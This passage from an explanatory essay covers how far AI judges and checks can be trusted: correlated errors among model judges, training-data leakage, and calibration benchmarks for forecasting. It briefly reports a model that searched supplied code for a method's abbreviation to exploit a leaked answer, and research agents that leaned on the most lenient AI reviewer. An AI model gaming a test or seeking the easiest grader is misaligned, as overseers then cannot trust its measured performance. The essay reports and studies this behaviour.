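The three leading models are worth 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Ten judges, made by giving each of five smaller open-weight models two different prompts, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. This effective number measures the independent information in the votes, not the accuracy of a majority vote.

Ignoring the overlap can produce a spurious finding. Hossain and colleagues had the ten judges vote on samples of 100 pairs and tested whether the votes significantly favoured one side. For one type of question, 28% of the samples gave a significant result when all 1,000 votes counted as independent evidence, but not when each pair counted once.

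Switching to another company's model did little to reduce the overlap. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one, but the small models were right on only about two thirds of the pairs. Adding five of them to six leading models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. Because the small models also added many mistakes, the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% without the others.

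A model may repeat another model's errors even when the two are different types of system. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper counts disagreements with human raters as errors, but it notes that the raters may have followed unwritten conventions. Some of the overlap could therefore come from the models reading the instructions more literally than the raters did.

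A second model is a real outside check if it can catch mistakes that the first would miss. The woman with the eclipse date could give another model a page from an almanac or have it run an astronomical program. She could also choose a model whose past errors about dates differ from the first model's. Another leading model has probably learned from much of the same text, so if she only asks it the same question, its agreement may add little evidence that the date is right.

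A useful judge also has to accept good work. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a reviewer, a separate run of the model that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and many of its criticisms matched those of the human experts. But both of the agents' papers deserved rejection, so we can't tell whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one. The agents could also consult three outside AI reviewing tools, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

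### Questions about the future

When a test's answers already exist, they can leak into a model's training data. When Owen and Bye gave their task to newer models, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, probably because its training data included the human researchers' paper. The model even searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation.

The answer to a question about the future can't leak in this way, because it doesn't exist yet. A model states a probability, someone records it, and the outcome later settles the question for every forecaster. If the question is precise enough, the score doesn't depend on the grader's taste.

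Measuring calibration takes many such questions. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, that is little evidence that 70% was the right figure. Even with 100 unrelated events that each have an 80% chance, luck alone will often make the number that happen differ from 80 by four or more. If fifty questions about one election all depend on the same swing in the vote, they provide far less evidence than fifty unrelated questions.

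KalshiBench, a test published in December 2025, used 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. The outcomes came after the models' training data ended. All five models were overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a calibration error (ECE) of 0.12, while a version of GPT-5.2 that reasoned at length had an error of 0.395 despite similar accuracy. Only one model had a better Brier score than a forecaster who gives every question the same probability, the share of events that happened. If 40% of events happen, for example, that forecaster scores 0.24. This is a low bar, though the comparison is slightly unfair to the models because nobody knows that share in advance.

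In October 2025, superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records, did better than the best model on a continuing test called ForecastBench. After an adjustment for difficulty, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101, where lower is better. These results predate the current models, which may have narrowed or closed the gap.

Experts can also misjudge what will happen. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median collaborator gave a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and neither paper did. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but they did not.

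### Events and successful action

An event such as the eclipse can settle a plain claim, much as a drink settles whether the traveller saw a lake. But no single event can show that a probability of 70% was right, so testing it requires a record of many forecasts.

Kumārila's objection to using successful action as a check applies here too, since someone has to observe the outcome, and people sometimes dispute how a forecasting question should be settled. But a mistake in reading the outcome is unlikely to have the same cause as a mistake in the forecast, so the event is still a good check.

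The main drawback of checking by events is the delay. Jayanta's traveller can act first and find out afterwards, but the woman has to book long before the eclipse. Events can help her decide only through a record of how the model's earlier forecasts turned out, and past eclipses are a poor test because their dates were probably in the model's training text.

Questions that settle within weeks can build a record quickly, but that record may be weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for decades ahead will be. Jayanta's inference from tested remedies to untested rituals has the same weakness. Developers also replace their models often, so a question that takes five years to settle will probably test a model that few people still use.
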